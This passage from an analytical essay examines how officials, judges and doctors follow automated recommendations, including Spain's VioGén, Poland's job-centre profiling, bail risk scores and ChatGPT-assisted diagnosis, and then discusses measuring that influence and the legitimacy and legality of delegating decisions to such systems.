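| Have had the score throughout | 95 |
| Had the score for eleven months, then lost it | 75 |

The immediate effect of seeing the score is 20 points (80 − 60). Getting used to the score adds a habituation effect of 15 points (95 − 80). The two add up to the global effect of 35 points (95 − 60). The fourth effect, which Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, is how much past use changes decisions made without the tool, here also 15 points (75 − 60).

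If the office waited until month 12 and then hid the score from half of its experienced caseworkers, it would compare 95 with 75 and report an effect of 20 points. The true difference from an office that never had the score is 35 points. The comparison misses the other 15 because using the score has changed how the caseworkers judge a file, and hiding it does not undo that change.

Wang and Baiocchi define the skilling effect but do not measure it, and they set it to zero in their simulations. They describe the evidence that AI tools erode people's skills as only beginning to emerge. Few trials could provide such evidence, since only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

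Their proposed design randomly assigns people to have the tool always, never, from a random date, or until a random date. It can be used to estimate all four effects but needs many people. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when there were enough decision-makers. That took about 175 when past exposure mattered a lot and about 3,700 when it mattered little. No single benefits office has 175 decision-makers, though a group of offices sharing one vendor might.

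### Files nobody opens and inputs somebody adjusts

A trial confined to the flagged files doesn't measure the score's influence on which files are opened. Suppose again that caseworkers would suspend 93 of the 100 flagged claimants without seeing a score and 95 after seeing one, so the recommendation has an effect of 2 points. If the office had no score and opened 100 of its 1,000 files at random, each of these claimants would have a 1 in 10 chance of scrutiny, and about 9 of them would lose their payments. The system as a whole therefore raises suspensions among them from about 9 to 95, and nearly all of that increase comes from selecting the files.

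The size of this effect depends on what the office would have done without the system. It might have relied on tip-offs or caseworkers' hunches, which would have picked out some of the same people. Any report of a counterfactual effect should therefore state the alternative it assumes.

To learn about the unflagged claimants, the office has to review some of their files. If it picked 45 of the 900 at random each month and caseworkers found grounds to suspend in 3, it could estimate that about 60 such cases go unnoticed (3 ÷ 45 × 900). An estimate from one month's sample would be rough, but combining a year of samples would make it usable. Caseworkers would also find claimants in the sample whom the office underpays.

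Staff can also work backwards from the result they want. Suppose a caseworker has already decided to suspend a payment, and she knows that ticking "income unclear" pushes the score over the threshold. She ticks the box, the score recommends suspension, and she agrees with it. This raises the agreement rate, even though she had made the decision before the score recommended it. Another caseworker might leave the box blank to protect a claimant she believes. The score still influences both caseworkers, since they have to work around it, but far less than the agreement rate suggests.

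Adjusted inputs also invalidate a threshold comparison, because somebody has then partly chosen who scores just above the threshold. Two warning signs are an unusual number of scores just past the threshold and inputs that change shortly before a decision. The Wisconsin trial reduced the risk by having clerks, not the judge, calculate the scores from existing records. An office whose caseworkers enter the data could have a second person re-enter a random sample and see whether the scores change.

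### The records an organisation needs

Most of these measurements are impossible if the office keeps only the final decisions. It needs the following for every case, including those that no caseworker opens:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The score and recommendation, even when hidden | Comparing like with like in a trial, and studying cases near the threshold |
| What the caseworker's screen displayed, and when | Knowing what she was responding to |
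| The model version and threshold in force | Separating a change in the system from a change in the staff |
| Every version of the inputs, with who changed them | Detecting adjusted inputs |
| The final decision, who made it, when, and any first answer | Calculating agreement, overrides and switches |
| Each caseworker's past use of the score | Separating immediate effects from habituation |
| How the file came to be opened or left closed | Measuring the effect of selection |

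The score a system displays can differ from the correct one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2022) describe a child-maltreatment hotline where a glitch caused the system to show call workers some wrong risk scores. Because researchers could tell which scores were wrong, they could examine whether workers overrode those scores more often than correct ones. If only the corrected scores had been recorded, a worker who followed a wrong score would have appeared to override a correct one.

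Detailed records of what people did do not make up for missing records of what the system showed them. At Georgia State University, advisers in a trial of algorithm-assisted advising logged 5,269 meetings with students, choosing from a list of 20 actions to describe what they had done. Schechtman and colleagues could use these logs to study the advisers' judgment, but the system's past risk predictions were unavailable, so they could not compare an adviser's actions with the prediction she had seen. A benefits office that buys its scores from a vendor could easily end up without past scores too, and the best time to prevent this is when it signs the contract.

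## How far do officials and judges follow automated recommendations?

Spanish police kept a computer's assessment of the danger to a woman in about 95% of cases, and Polish job counsellors kept a computer's classification of an unemployed person in more than 99%. A judge in Wisconsin made much the same bail decisions with a risk score as without one. The Spanish and Polish figures are agreement rates, which can be high even if the computer has no influence, while the Wisconsin result comes from a randomised trial and estimates how much the score changed the judge's decisions. To interpret these results, it helps to know what each official was allowed to change, how long a case took and what else the official knew about it.

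### Police in Spain

Since 2007, police in most of Spain have used VioGén, an Interior Ministry system that assesses the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer goes through a form with the woman and marks each item, such as the man's use of a weapon, as present or absent. A formula weighs the answers and assigns one of five levels of risk. Each level has its own protection measures, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). At the lowest levels, officers check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they may guard her house or track the man's movements.

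The 95% figure is older than most of the publications that repeat it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, takes it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas. Officials also gave a figure of about 95% to The New York Times, but its article, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, does not give a period or a number of cases, so this could be a newer count or the old one repeated.

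The tool has changed since 2014. In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which estimates the risk that the man will kill and can raise the level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled. Since then, officers may have had less reason to raise levels by hand, or they may have begun to doubt the higher levels. A rate from 2014 can't show whether either happened.

Officers may have been able to raise a risk level but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch mentions only increases, as does Eticas in its own summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. If so, the 95% agreement rate includes every case in which an officer thought the level too high but had to leave it. Suppose that in 100 cases officers would have chosen a higher level in 5, a lower one in 15 and the same one in 80. The agreement rate would be 95%, although officers agreed with the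 system's level in only 80% of cases.

Eticas treats the 95% agreement rate as evidence that officers are handing their own agency to the system, and at one point writes that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. But the rate is a share of cases, not of officers. If every officer raised the level in one case out of 20, the rate would still be 95%, even though every officer would have overridden the system.

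There are better reasons to suspect that officers defer to VioGén. A police union told The New York Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, and a commander in Seville said that about 20 new cases arrive there every day. A psychologist who advises the programme said that investigations depended on the officer's experience before VioGén, which now guides them. But officers still have some influence through the questionnaire, because they turn what the women say into yes or no answers. More than 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire, which many had to answer in a state of shock.

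The assessment also goes to prosecutors and judges. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing the system's finding of negligible risk and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2022 another court granted an order to Lobna Hemid, whom the system had rated at low risk. Her husband largely ignored the order and killed her. Judges therefore did not always refuse an order when the rating was low, but two cases cannot show how often the rating decided the outcome.

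The Interior Ministry disputes some of the criticism of VioGén. The New York Times examined reviews of 98 homicides and found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. The ministry replied that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. That reply concerns the system's accuracy and has no bearing on whether officers defer to it. Eticas offered the ministry a free internal audit, which the ministry did not take up. Eticas then worked without access to the code or the data, and it concedes that its external methods cannot be conclusive.

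In 2025 the ministry replaced the system with VioGén 2. Sanz Gallardo reports that the new version drops the "no risk" category, requires officers to record qualitative information about the woman's situation, and adds personal protection plans. These changes could give officers more grounds to disagree with the formula, but Sanz Gallardo gives no new count of overrides, so it is unclear whether they disagree more often.

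Sanz Gallardo's main addition is an explanation of why officers might defer. The assigned level works as an anchor, a first value that influences how officers judge everything they consider afterwards, and it is already linked to a set of police measures. The link to measures seems the stronger reason. In a new case the officer completes the form before any level appears, so the level can't bias that interview. It can still affect whether the officer raises the level, and how officers hear the woman's answers at later assessments. The link to measures can influence officers from the start, because an officer who accepts the level already has most of a plan.

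### Job counsellors in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a profiling tool that sorted every unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in profile I needed little help, people in profile II could apply for the widest range of services, and people in profile III, about a third of the total in the early years, could get very little in practice. The tool calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen after interviewing the person. The counsellor then accepted the profile or changed it.

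*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles in the early period. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used their power to override the tool at least once. Over the longer run, corrections stayed below 4%.

To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it registered all changes, which the ministry could inspect. The ministry's training material allowed a change when the counsellor sensed that a person's attitude didn't match their answers, which presents the override mainly as a guard against dishonest applicants. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

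The counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day.

The low override rate owed more to how the ministry had organised counsellors' work than to trust in the tool. In a 2016 government survey of 327 job centres, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise found counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. This does not look like automation bias, since these counsellors often didn't believe the tool.

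Agreement with the software also concealed a good deal of human judgment, because counsellors could influence the profile before the software calculated it. They were advised not to show the unemployed person the list of possible answers, so they asked open questions and chose the closest option themselves. If someone would work abroad only for high enough pay, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as readiness to go. Counsellors probably never asked some of the questions, because they thought they knew the answers.

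The tool's list of 22 reasons why a person might have difficulty taking a job did not include homelessness, and counsellors found ways around this. One ticked "too much competition" if the only problem seemed to be the lack of an address, and poor self-presentation if the problem was hygiene. Another looked for a listed reason that might also apply, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automated scoring produced. In that case the counsellor decided the outcome, but if she did so by adjusting the answers, the statistics would count it as agreement with the tool.

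Unemployed people could also influence the result. The questionnaire eventually circulated on the internet, and Flaszyńska (2020) writes in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that some people gave the answers that led to profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. Many had registered mainly for the health insurance. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer made the final decision in many areas, while in others it was one part of a broader diagnosis. The national override rate of 0.58% covers both kinds of area and includes people who chose their answers to get profile III.

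The Polish Ombudsman challenged the profiling of unemployed people before the country's Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny). The Tribunal's unanimous ruling of June 2018, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), allowed the law to omit a separate appeal against a profile. But it struck down the provision under which the minister had issued the profiling regulation, because parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the tool could use. It gave the government twelve months before the provision lapsed. Neither decision depended on how closely counsellors followed the tool or how carefully they had to review its results.

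The government abolished profiling in June 2019, although it could have kept it by moving the data rules into a statute. In its explanation to the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, it cited the survey of job centres and criticism from the state auditors as well as the ruling. The questionnaire remained available as an optional aid. Flaszyńska reports that the formula for its two scales did not change, but counsellors no longer had to produce a score, and the result no longer restricted the help they could offer.

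### Judges who keep their own counsel

The best evidence of weak influence comes from Imai and colleagues' trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where risk scores had little overall effect on a judge's bail decisions. The scores estimated whether an arrested person would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the scores made the decisions more accurate (*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, 2024). The judge could err by demanding cash bail from someone who would have complied without it, or by releasing someone without cash bail who then missed court or offended.

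The scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the scores alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own. Their weak influence therefore seems to have done little harm in this court. But the trial covered one county and in effect one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general. The accuracy measure also counts only how people behave after release, and omits the harms of jailing someone, such as their family's lost income.

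An automated system's influence can also fade. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges a risk score to use when sentencing people convicted of felonies. At first, the judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low scores. But they appeared to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores had reduced reoffending.

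Part of the reason was a disagreement about aims. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raised the score, but the judges kept treating youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may accept the prediction completely and still think a young person deserves less punishment. Counting this as a failure to use the tool assumes that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent reoffending.

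Other overrides are mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who departed from an algorithm's recommendation. Errors can't simply be counted, because a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have offended if released. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared judges who received similar cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

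If 20 of the benefits office's 100 flags are wrong and caseworkers override 5, choosing those 5 at random would correct one wrong flag on average. Caseworkers who also correct only one are doing "no better than random". Reading the files has not improved their choices, and their other four overrides have cancelled justified suspensions.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to striking events. This finding may be consistent with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge outperformed the scores. That judge could be one of the better ones, or the Wisconsin scores could be worse than the algorithm in this study. A court that wants to know whether its overrides help would have to check each judge separately, because an average would hide the few who improve on the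 recommendations.

### Screeners and advisers with information of their own

Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation, and they see a risk score for each call. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when a glitch made some scores wrong, screeners were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the score.

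This result goes against the idea that people follow whatever appears on the screen. The screeners had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they had some basis for noticing when a score did not fit. However, the fault did not affect cases at random, and the cases with wrong scores may have been unusual in other ways. The screeners also did not catch every error. They followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but they may still have followed many wrong ones.

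Advisers in the Georgia State University trial also used knowledge that the algorithm lacked, because they met students regularly and heard about their money problems, family circumstances and career plans. Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the help an adviser gave was related to a student's later results in a way that the algorithm's data could not explain. Five types of help passed this test, and the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly tailored to the student using information the algorithm didn't have. The advisers' written comments were consistent with these findings.

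Schechtman and colleagues point out that passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. An adviser might learn that a student is about to drop out and give advice that makes no difference, and the advice would still be related to the student dropping out. The advisers also chose from twenty kinds of help, while the alert only identified students at risk, so they had far more to decide than a Spanish officer whose form ends in one of five levels.

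### Doctors and language models

VioGén outputs a risk level without reasons, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give advice on almost any question and fluent reasons for it. Those reasons could help a professional spot an error, or they could make the error more convincing.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

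The gap of about 12 points is an average over all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the gap on the other three would be about 23 points. That is a large effect for advice that doctors were free to ignore, and training in AI did not prevent it. But it is well short of complete deference, since many doctors evidently rejected the bad advice or never consulted it.

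An earlier experiment found the opposite problem, with doctors getting little of the benefit that the language model GPT-4 could apparently have given them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with prompts written by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

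The two experiments suggest that doctors can be swayed by a model's errors and still fail to benefit from its strengths. The same office staff could easily do both. A professional who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some of each, and changing how much she trusts the model overall only trades one kind of mistake for the other.

Both experiments used written cases, so participants had no patient waiting and did not have to answer to anyone afterwards. The models used are now well behind the best. A better model makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice, so it is unclear how using one would change the results. Judges and benefits officials also get less feedback on their decisions than doctors do. It usually becomes clear whether a diagnosis was right, but a judge may never find out whether a detained person would have come back to court.

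### Conditions that go with deference

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected the setting in which people work. It uses the Polish case to sort the relevant conditions into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The other field studies support this broader view. Override rates are low where people have many cases and little time, and where the tool's categories lead straight to a fixed set of measures. In Poland, officials who overrode the tool also had to give a written reason that the ministry could inspect.

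The difficulty of disagreeing cannot be the whole explanation, because screeners in Allegheny County sometimes needed a supervisor's approval and still departed from wrong scores more than from right ones. They had a source of information apart from the tool, as did the Georgia State advisers. The bail judges whose overrides beat the algorithm also had one and seem to have used it. A Polish counsellor with four minutes and a list of fixed answers had much less chance to learn anything the tool did not already contain. Having their own aims can also lead officials and judges to depart from recommendations, as with the Virginia judges who remained lenient toward young people.

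None of these field studies varied the conditions one at a time. The Polish counsellors had heavy workloads, their overrides were monitored, and many of them disliked the tool, so nobody can tell how much each condition affected the override rate. For the same reason, nobody can use these studies to estimate how many more overrides doubling the interview time would produce.

The numbers also don't support a ranking of countries or professions. Polish counsellors kept 99.4% of results and Spanish police kept 95%, but the counsellors did not necessarily defer more. They chose among three profiles and could adjust the answers first, while the police had five levels and may have been able to move a case only upwards. The Wisconsin result is even less comparable because it is not an agreement rate. The judge in that trial also had a court hearing to rely on, so a difference between judges and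 police might come from the hearing rather than the profession.

Spain could get a much more informative figure by having officers record a level of risk before VioGén displays one. The ministry could then calculate the officers' switch fraction. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggested to The New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the machine's. To avoid withholding protection from anyone while it collected the data, the ministry could protect each woman according to the higher of the two levels.

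## Who is entitled to hand a decision to an automated system?

Poland's profiling tool lost its legal basis because a minister had used a regulation to settle matters that required a statute from parliament. In cases like this, courts decide whether a body had the legal power to hand over a decision, while political philosophers ask whether it had the moral right to do so. The answers can differ because a legislature can lawfully grant a power that nobody ought to hold.

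### Who, how and for what

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar asks three questions about any power: what its holder uses it for, how they use it, and who is entitled to hold it. At the benefits office, the "what" question concerns aims, such as stopping fraud. The "how" question concerns procedure, such as whether claimants get notice and a chance to reply. The "who" question is whether the office, the caseworker or the vendor has any right to decide.

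Lazar keeps the questions apart because good aims and good procedure don't establish who has the right to govern. Procedure gives the claimant some power over the office, because she can hold it to its own rules, but it doesn't explain why the office gets to make those rules. Lazar's example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but Facebook alone decided to create it. In Lazar's view, the right to govern a community has to come from that community, through democratic procedures.

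A fraud score can raise a question of authority even though it gives nobody an order. Lazar makes the general point with an imaginary virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes it impossible to break the rules. Its designers never issue commands or punish anyone, yet we would still want to know what entitles them to decide what the inhabitants can do. The vendor's threshold works a little like this, because it fixes which 100 claimants can come under suspicion this month.

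### Why accuracy, fairness and acceptance are not enough

Stone and Mittelstadt classify accuracy, efficiency and fairness as answers to the "how" question. They accept that a good purpose can sometimes justify using a power that nobody should have. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but it was still right to enforce the law against murder, and doing so did not make it legitimate. Similarly, if a vendor switched on a score without asking the benefits office and it exposed a real fraud, the office might be right to act on the discovery, even though the vendor had no right to switch the score on.

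Public acceptance has a different weakness because appearances can mislead people. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes this approach and says that people recognise an authority when its decisions appear reasoned, authored and answerable. But Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until their misconduct came out. They expect more mistakes of this kind about automated systems, which are often secret, look objective and soon become part of daily life. The benefits office could use its score for years without a complaint from the 900 unflagged claimants, because they had never heard of it.

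In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that people have reason to care whether decision-makers listen to them, whatever the outcome. They are replying to Holm, who argues that accuracy and fairness fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm used in referral decisions. Their evidence includes an experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Letting the groups discuss and change the division made the algorithm seem fairer, even though 80% of them left the division as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

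The experiment is suggestive, but Wielinga and Buijsman admit that its result has another explanation. By trying alternatives, participants may have learned that the algorithm's division was the best available, in which case the outcome persuaded them. The experiment also measured whether people thought the procedure was fair, and Stone and Mittelstadt would say that perceived fairness cannot settle whether anyone was entitled to impose the procedure.

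### When a system creates a new power relation

Stone and Mittelstadt think an automated system needs its own justification when it creates a new power relation, either because someone new gains power over the people subject to a decision or because an existing decision-maker's power changes substantially. An employer that may already hire and fire can generally use software to help without new permission. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in pretrial detention decisions, created a new power relation in both ways. Its maker, Northpointe, gained influence that had belonged to the state, and judges began relying on calculations that they could not easily examine.

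The benefits office is a similar case. The vendor now helps decide whom caseworkers investigate. The office has also gained the power to screen all 1,000 files using the score, whereas caseworkers could read only about 100 a month.

Himmelreich, in *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), denies that AI creates a demand for legitimation. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he argues that governments use AI inside systems that were already coercive, and that AI does not make the coercion more pervasive. The benefits office already had the legislature's authority to stop payments before it bought the score. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the amount of coercion is irrelevant, because the new relation needs justifying even if the office stops no more payments than before.

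The reply is convincing about the vendor, because no legislature ever gave it a say in whom the office investigates. It is less convincing about the staff. A new manual telling caseworkers to start with files that lack payslips would also change their power somewhat, and hardly anyone thinks a manual needs its own authorisation. The answer then depends on what counts as a substantial change, and Stone and Mittelstadt give no test for that. One possible test is whether the legislators who granted the original power would recognise what the office now does as what they allowed. They would probably recognise the manual, but they might not recognise monthly screening of every claimant by a private firm's model.

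The two sides are closer on remedies. Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, partly because participation takes resources and overlaps with existing institutions. He would rather make government administration more democratic. Stone and Mittelstadt also want to work through existing legislatures and regulators. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues think Himmelreich's kind of scepticism goes too far. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), they reject eight common arguments against democratising AI.

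### Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation

If the fraud score does need its own justification, the office could try to get it from the claimants' consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. The office could tell claimants about the score, although many would not be able to follow how the model weighs their data. Making consent voluntary is harder, because a person who needs the payment for rent cannot get the money elsewhere. A ticked box on the claim form saying "I agree to automated scoring" would therefore be weak evidence of valid consent. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. Consent might still be enough for something a claimant can easily refuse, such as automatic text reminders.

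Under the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, power is legitimate if its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject, whether or not anyone has actually agreed to it. They must defend those essentials with reasons that people of any religion or moral outlook could accept. The office can give such reasons for treating claimants equally, but not a decisive one for flagging 100 people a month instead of 50. Flagging more people catches more fraud but also disturbs more innocent people, and reasonable people weigh these differently. Rawls did not expect public reason to settle most political questions, and running a fraud score consists largely of details like this.

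Stone and Mittelstadt find democratic authorisation the most promising option because it gives each citizen equal influence, even when citizens disagree. It doesn't require a vote on every technical setting. Legislatures authorise insurers this way, by setting capital requirements and forbidding discrimination without fixing anyone's premium. For the benefits office, a statute might permit a score to select files, cap the share of claimants it can flag, and forbid the vendor from changing the threshold without the office's approval.

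An office can't claim the legislature's authority for an automated system if the legislature never considered the matter. A statute telling the office to "prevent fraud" is weak evidence that anyone authorised an automated fraud score. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), Mei and Broyde criticise American governments for routinely deploying algorithms without legislative authorisation. They want local bodies, such as tenant councils, to have the standing to refuse a system in their own domain.

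Authorisation is also weaker when political influence is unequal, and people on benefits usually have less influence than most. Stone and Mittelstadt treat this as a matter of degree, so an imperfect democracy still gives real, if imperfect, authorisation. That seems right, though it means the case for the score's legitimacy is weakest for the people it is used on.

### Can a more accurate system gain authority?

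The philosopher Joseph Raz grounds authority in the service it does for the people under it. Under his test, which Rubel, Castro and Pham quote in *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy*, a person normally has authority over someone who would better comply with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by working things out alone. They give the example of a wildlife tour guide who says it is time to leave the animals. The tourists should go, because they have reason to stay alive and the guide is the better judge of the danger.

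Accuracy matters directly on this view. Suppose the score is right in 90 of 100 flagged files, and a caseworker judging alone is right in 80. She has good reason to suspend only payments that are not due, and she would do that better by following the score. By Raz's test, the score therefore has some claim to authority over the caseworker, at least if she can't tell which 10 flags are wrong.

It is much harder to get from there to authority over the claimant. The tourists serve their own ends by doing what the guide says, but the claimant isn't told to do anything. The office stops her money, and if she was entitled to it, this doesn't help her act on any reason she has. A follower of Raz could answer that claimants have reason to support a scheme that pays the right people, and that an accurate score serves that reason. But this argument would also support an equally accurate score that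 the vendor had switched on without asking. Raz later added a condition that helps here, which is that following the authority must matter more than deciding for oneself. Many people would say that a political community should decide for itself how it treats its poorest members, even if it sometimes decides badly.

Rubel and colleagues discuss another problem, raised by the philosopher Fabienne Peter. For most political decisions, nobody has enough evidence to establish the best answer, so nobody can show that they are the better judge. A fraud score can be more accurate only by some measure of fraud, and people may disagree about the measure. Peter would follow the best judgment where someone can establish it and otherwise decide democratically. Rubel and colleagues combine these approaches, so that a policy needs less democratic support as the evidence for it improves.

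Their test case, PredPol, shows how strong the evidence would have to be. The software directs police patrols to places where it predicts crime. During a pilot in Santa Cruz, California, burglaries in July 2011 were 27% lower than a year earlier, but a drop in one city does not show that the software caused it. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, tested a similar system and found no statistically significant effect on crime. Some officers also stayed inside the boxes that the software drew on the map, so they were not quite carrying out the policy that anyone had evidence for.

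A more accurate score therefore gives a legislature a better reason to authorise its use, but does not replace the authorisation. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* goes further and describes a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable. Greater accuracy would not shrink this core, because the claim is about who answers for a decision, not how good the output is.

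### Passing on a statutory power

Under public law in Britain and other common-law countries, a body that receives a power from a statute generally can't pass it on unless the statute allows this. Ministers could not do their work if this rule were applied strictly, so in *Carltona* (1943) the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, with the minister answerable to Parliament. Casale's *Around the Black Box* (2021) proposes using this principle to challenge machine-learning systems in government, on the ground that they leave no accountable and identifiable human behind the decision.

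A legislature can make exceptions to the rule against passing on a power. The UK's Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The rule therefore matters most where the statute is silent, or where officials let a system do more than the statute permits.

Officials can break the rule against delegation without formally delegating anything. In *Lavender* (1970), a British housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. Caseworkers who suspend a payment whenever an automated score indicates it are in much the same position, even though they sign every letter themselves. A court would not have to measure how the score changed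 their decisions, because evidence that they follow it as a general practice would be enough.

A related doctrine forbids an authority from fettering its discretion, which means binding it in advance. The House of Lords held in *British Oxygen* (1970) that an authority may adopt a policy if it stays willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The benefits office may therefore treat the score as a starting point, but it may not forbid caseworkers from departing from it unless the statute takes away their discretion.

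Software makes this rule easy to break by accident. Smuha explains in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (2024) that turning a rule into code means settling its interpretation beforehand. Belgian law lets migrants apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase the legislature deliberately left open. A programmer would have to list the circumstances, which would exclude any that nobody had foreseen. In Indiana, an automated welfare system treated even a missed phone call from a caseworker as a refusal to cooperate, and the person lost their benefits. In Idaho, a formula for disabled adults' care budgets deducted $8,095 if someone had an additional neurological impairment, when a human assessor would have seen immediately that the budget should increase.

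### Is a computer-generated letter a decision?

The Australian taxpayer in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) owed more than A$1 million, including interest. A tax official keyed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter stating that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest. Pintarich paid this amount. The tax office then said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest.

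The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, reasoning that automated decisions were becoming ordinary and that an authority should not be able to disown something it had sent out in the form of a decision.

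The majority's view protects an authority from a machine's mistakes, but if an output is not a decision, a person may also be unable to challenge it under laws that allow courts to review "decisions". Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a program's output as the official's own decision. Without such a statute, it is hard to say whether a caseworker who approves a suspension letter without reading it has made a decision. She acted deliberately, but it is doubtful that she reached a conclusion about the claimant.

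The question is also unsettled elsewhere. Sinclair, in *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), asks whether an administrative decision in the UK requires human cognition. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) considers whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. It also cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who has found respectable reasons for rubber-stamping. For example, it can let overworked officials make decent decisions with limited resources. Those reasons are stronger for routine approvals than for stopping someone's income.

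### The duty to inquire into the tool

Even a caseworker who has the power to decide and reaches her own conclusion may act unlawfully if she has no good basis for trusting the score. Huq, in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026), derives this from the House of Lords' 1976 decision in *Tameside*. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

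Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the official's inquiries must cover the tool as well as the facts of the case. She, or the authority she acts for, should know whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should inquire further the more she relies on it. This duty would apply even when a person is involved enough in the decision that the UK's statutory safeguards for solely automated decisions do not apply.

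For the benefits office, this makes measuring the score's influence a legal matter. A modest check might be enough if the score changes 2 suspensions in 100, but if it changes 35, the office should have evidence about how often the flags are wrong, preferably for claimants like its own. An office that has recorded only its agreement rate can't tell how many suspensions the score changes, so it can't know how much inquiry it is obliged to make.

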